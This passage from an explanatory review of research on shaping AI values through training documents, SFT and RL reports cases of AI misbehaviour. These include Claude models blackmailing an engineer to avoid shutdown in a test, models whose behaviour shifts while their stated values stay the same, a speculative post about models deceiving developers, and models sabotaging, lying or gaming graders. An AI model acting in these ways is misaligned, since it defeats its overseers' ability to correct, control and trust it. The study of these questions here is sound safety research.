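On multiple-choice questions like those in the original study, the three copies still ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller. When the models acted as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly. In conversations, the copies trained on the two sets of documents behaved similarly, and at least as well as the third copy. OpenAI suggests that reading about AI misconduct may make it easier for a model to learn to avoid it. Tice and colleagues had also found that, after SFT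 and DPO, their model trained on extra text about misbehaving AIs made fewer misaligned choices than the baseline. This is a difficulty for Millidge's view, because someone who read these documents would probably have predicted the opposite.

Anthropic got better results in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) by training Claude models on documents about Claude's constitution and fictional stories about admirable AIs. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, this training reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories targeted this kind of test. In a separate experiment with a smaller Claude model, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through RL.

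The two companies' results may differ because they used different RL. Anthropic's rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged, while OpenAI's rewarded correct answers. The documents and tests differed too. The results suggest that early lessons can survive RL that supports them, but most developers need those lessons to survive RL that doesn't.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They invented a world in which AI dispatchers assign crews to trading voyages. One set of documents described dispatchers who follow a charter of fair-allocation rules, and another described dispatchers who choose the cheapest crew. The researchers trained each model, which had 110 billion weights, on 190 million tokens from one set, then on 8,192 examples in which both approaches pick the same crew. On test voyages where the two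 approaches pick different crews, the model trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and the model trained on the cost documents chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

They then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones in which the right answer was the cheapest crew and not the charter's choice. The first model now followed the charter only 13% of the time. In the reverse experiment, the second model's preference for the cheapest crew fell from 92% to 46%. This seems less strange given that the other 98% of examples fit both approaches equally well, so every example that could distinguish between them favored the same one. In conversation, the first model still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so asking it about its values would not have revealed the change.

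RL weakened the effect of the documents even without conflicting examples. Documents about the charter raised the rate at which a smaller model followed it by 34 percentage points after SFT, but by only 8 after RL without written reasoning. This is surprising because on-policy training usually keeps a model close to its starting point. One possible explanation is that comparing prices is easier than applying several rules, so attempts to find the cheapest crew succeeded more often and RL reinforced them. When Baines and colleagues let the model reason in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

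Describing a rule also works less well than demonstrating it. The later examples all followed the charter but left out two of its seven clauses. Reading about the charter raised the rate at which the 110-billion-weight model followed those two clauses from 19% to 53%, and the gain was smaller when the documents described the clauses without showing anyone applying them. Most of these experiments used one random seed, and the dispatch task is much simpler than acting ethically in the real world. They are still the most informative of these studies about control, because they test whether a lesson holds up against training that contradicts it.

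### Whether this could backfire

*Alignment pretraining could backfire*, an online post, argues that documents about well-behaved AIs may become dangerous as models get more capable. A capable model could recognise the documents as fabricated, since nothing else in its training data refers to them. It could then conclude that its developers had tried to control its view of the world because they didn't trust it. Many fictional characters discover that they were raised to believe a lie and rebel against whoever told it. A model that identified with those characters might start deceiving its developers.

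The post is explicitly speculative, and nobody has observed this happening. One commenter points out that developers don't need to deceive the model, since they can say that the stories are synthetic and explain their purpose. Another doubts that a model would single out these documents among the many kinds of synthetic text it trains on. A 2025 study mentioned in the discussion found that the apparent reliability of a document's source had little effect on how well a model absorbed its content. But that study used about 20 million tokens, compared with 11 billion in Tice and colleagues' dataset, and it also found that beliefs contradicting basic knowledge of the world were fragile.

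The replies are convincing about labelled stories, and Kutasov and colleagues' stories were already clearly fictional. The worry applies much more strongly to Millidge's idea of training a model in a subtly false world, because that plan depends on deceiving the model. A model capable enough to need such a test might also be able to notice the deception.

### What developers can still control

The distinction between data and learning rule remains useful for a single training stage with frozen data, because developers can still change either one while keeping the other fixed.

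But a model's values come from more than one stage of training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models identical fine-tuning to shape their values, but the models adopted different values because they had earlier been trained on different documents about how they should behave. An audit of the fine-tuning data would have found no difference between the two models. Frozen data can also come from an earlier loop, as some of the goblin examples in GPT-5.5's training data probably did. When training has several stages, it is more useful to ask, for each thing a developer can change, what an audit of the training text would miss.

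The starting model determines which outputs are common enough for a reward to strengthen. *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that a pretrained model guides exploration but also seems to limit it early in RL, and that extra SFT beforehand limits it further. But long training with periodic policy resets can lead to strategies the starting model lacked, according to research described in the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026). Auditing the training text can't show how a particular model will respond to it, since the same lists of numbers can give one model a preference for owls and leave another unchanged.

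Prompts and environments affect which situations a model meets and how it responds to them. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude on about 10,000 responses in which it resisted a temptation to misbehave, but this reduced its misconduct in similar tests only from 22% to 15%. They then generated responses under prompts that encouraged ethical reasoning and removed those prompts before training. The best prompt reduced the rate to about 3%. An audit that looked only for misconduct would have passed both datasets, and neither contained the prompt that led to the larger reduction. Prompts that stay in place during training also affect behaviour. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that telling a model firmly not to cheat can make its other behaviour worse if it learns to cheat anyway.

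Changing the reward can have broad effects, good or bad. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and found improvements well beyond the areas they trained on. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that rewarding correct answers also reduced the variety of answers to problems the model hadn't yet solved, which may make those problems harder to solve later. An audit can show what a model did to earn its rewards, but usually not why. OpenAI warns that a model may learn to pursue whatever its grader rewards while its behaviour in training looks correct.

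A filter can remove a behaviour, but it can also make anything that tends to accompany the kept outputs more common. Someone who reads only the kept outputs can't tell what has become more common, and comparing them with the unfiltered outputs takes a lot of data. An auditor would need about 160,000 answers from before filtering, and as many from after, to have an 80% chance of detecting that a filter had raised the share of answers containing a phrase from 1% to 1.1%.

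An audit of the first batch can't show how often such a preference can compound, because that depends on the refresh schedule. With new samples every round, the phrase's share would double roughly every seven rounds while it was still rare, so an auditor who checked every seven rounds could notice the trend early.

The last means of control is the share of data from outside the loop. Outside data can limit drift and preserve rare content, but even a small share can have a very large effect, as the 164 conflicting examples did. Someone who read 50 random examples from that dataset would have a 36% chance of seeing none of the 164. An auditor who did find one might reasonably dismiss it as part of an unimportant 2%, unless they also noticed that the other 98% fitted both motives equally well.
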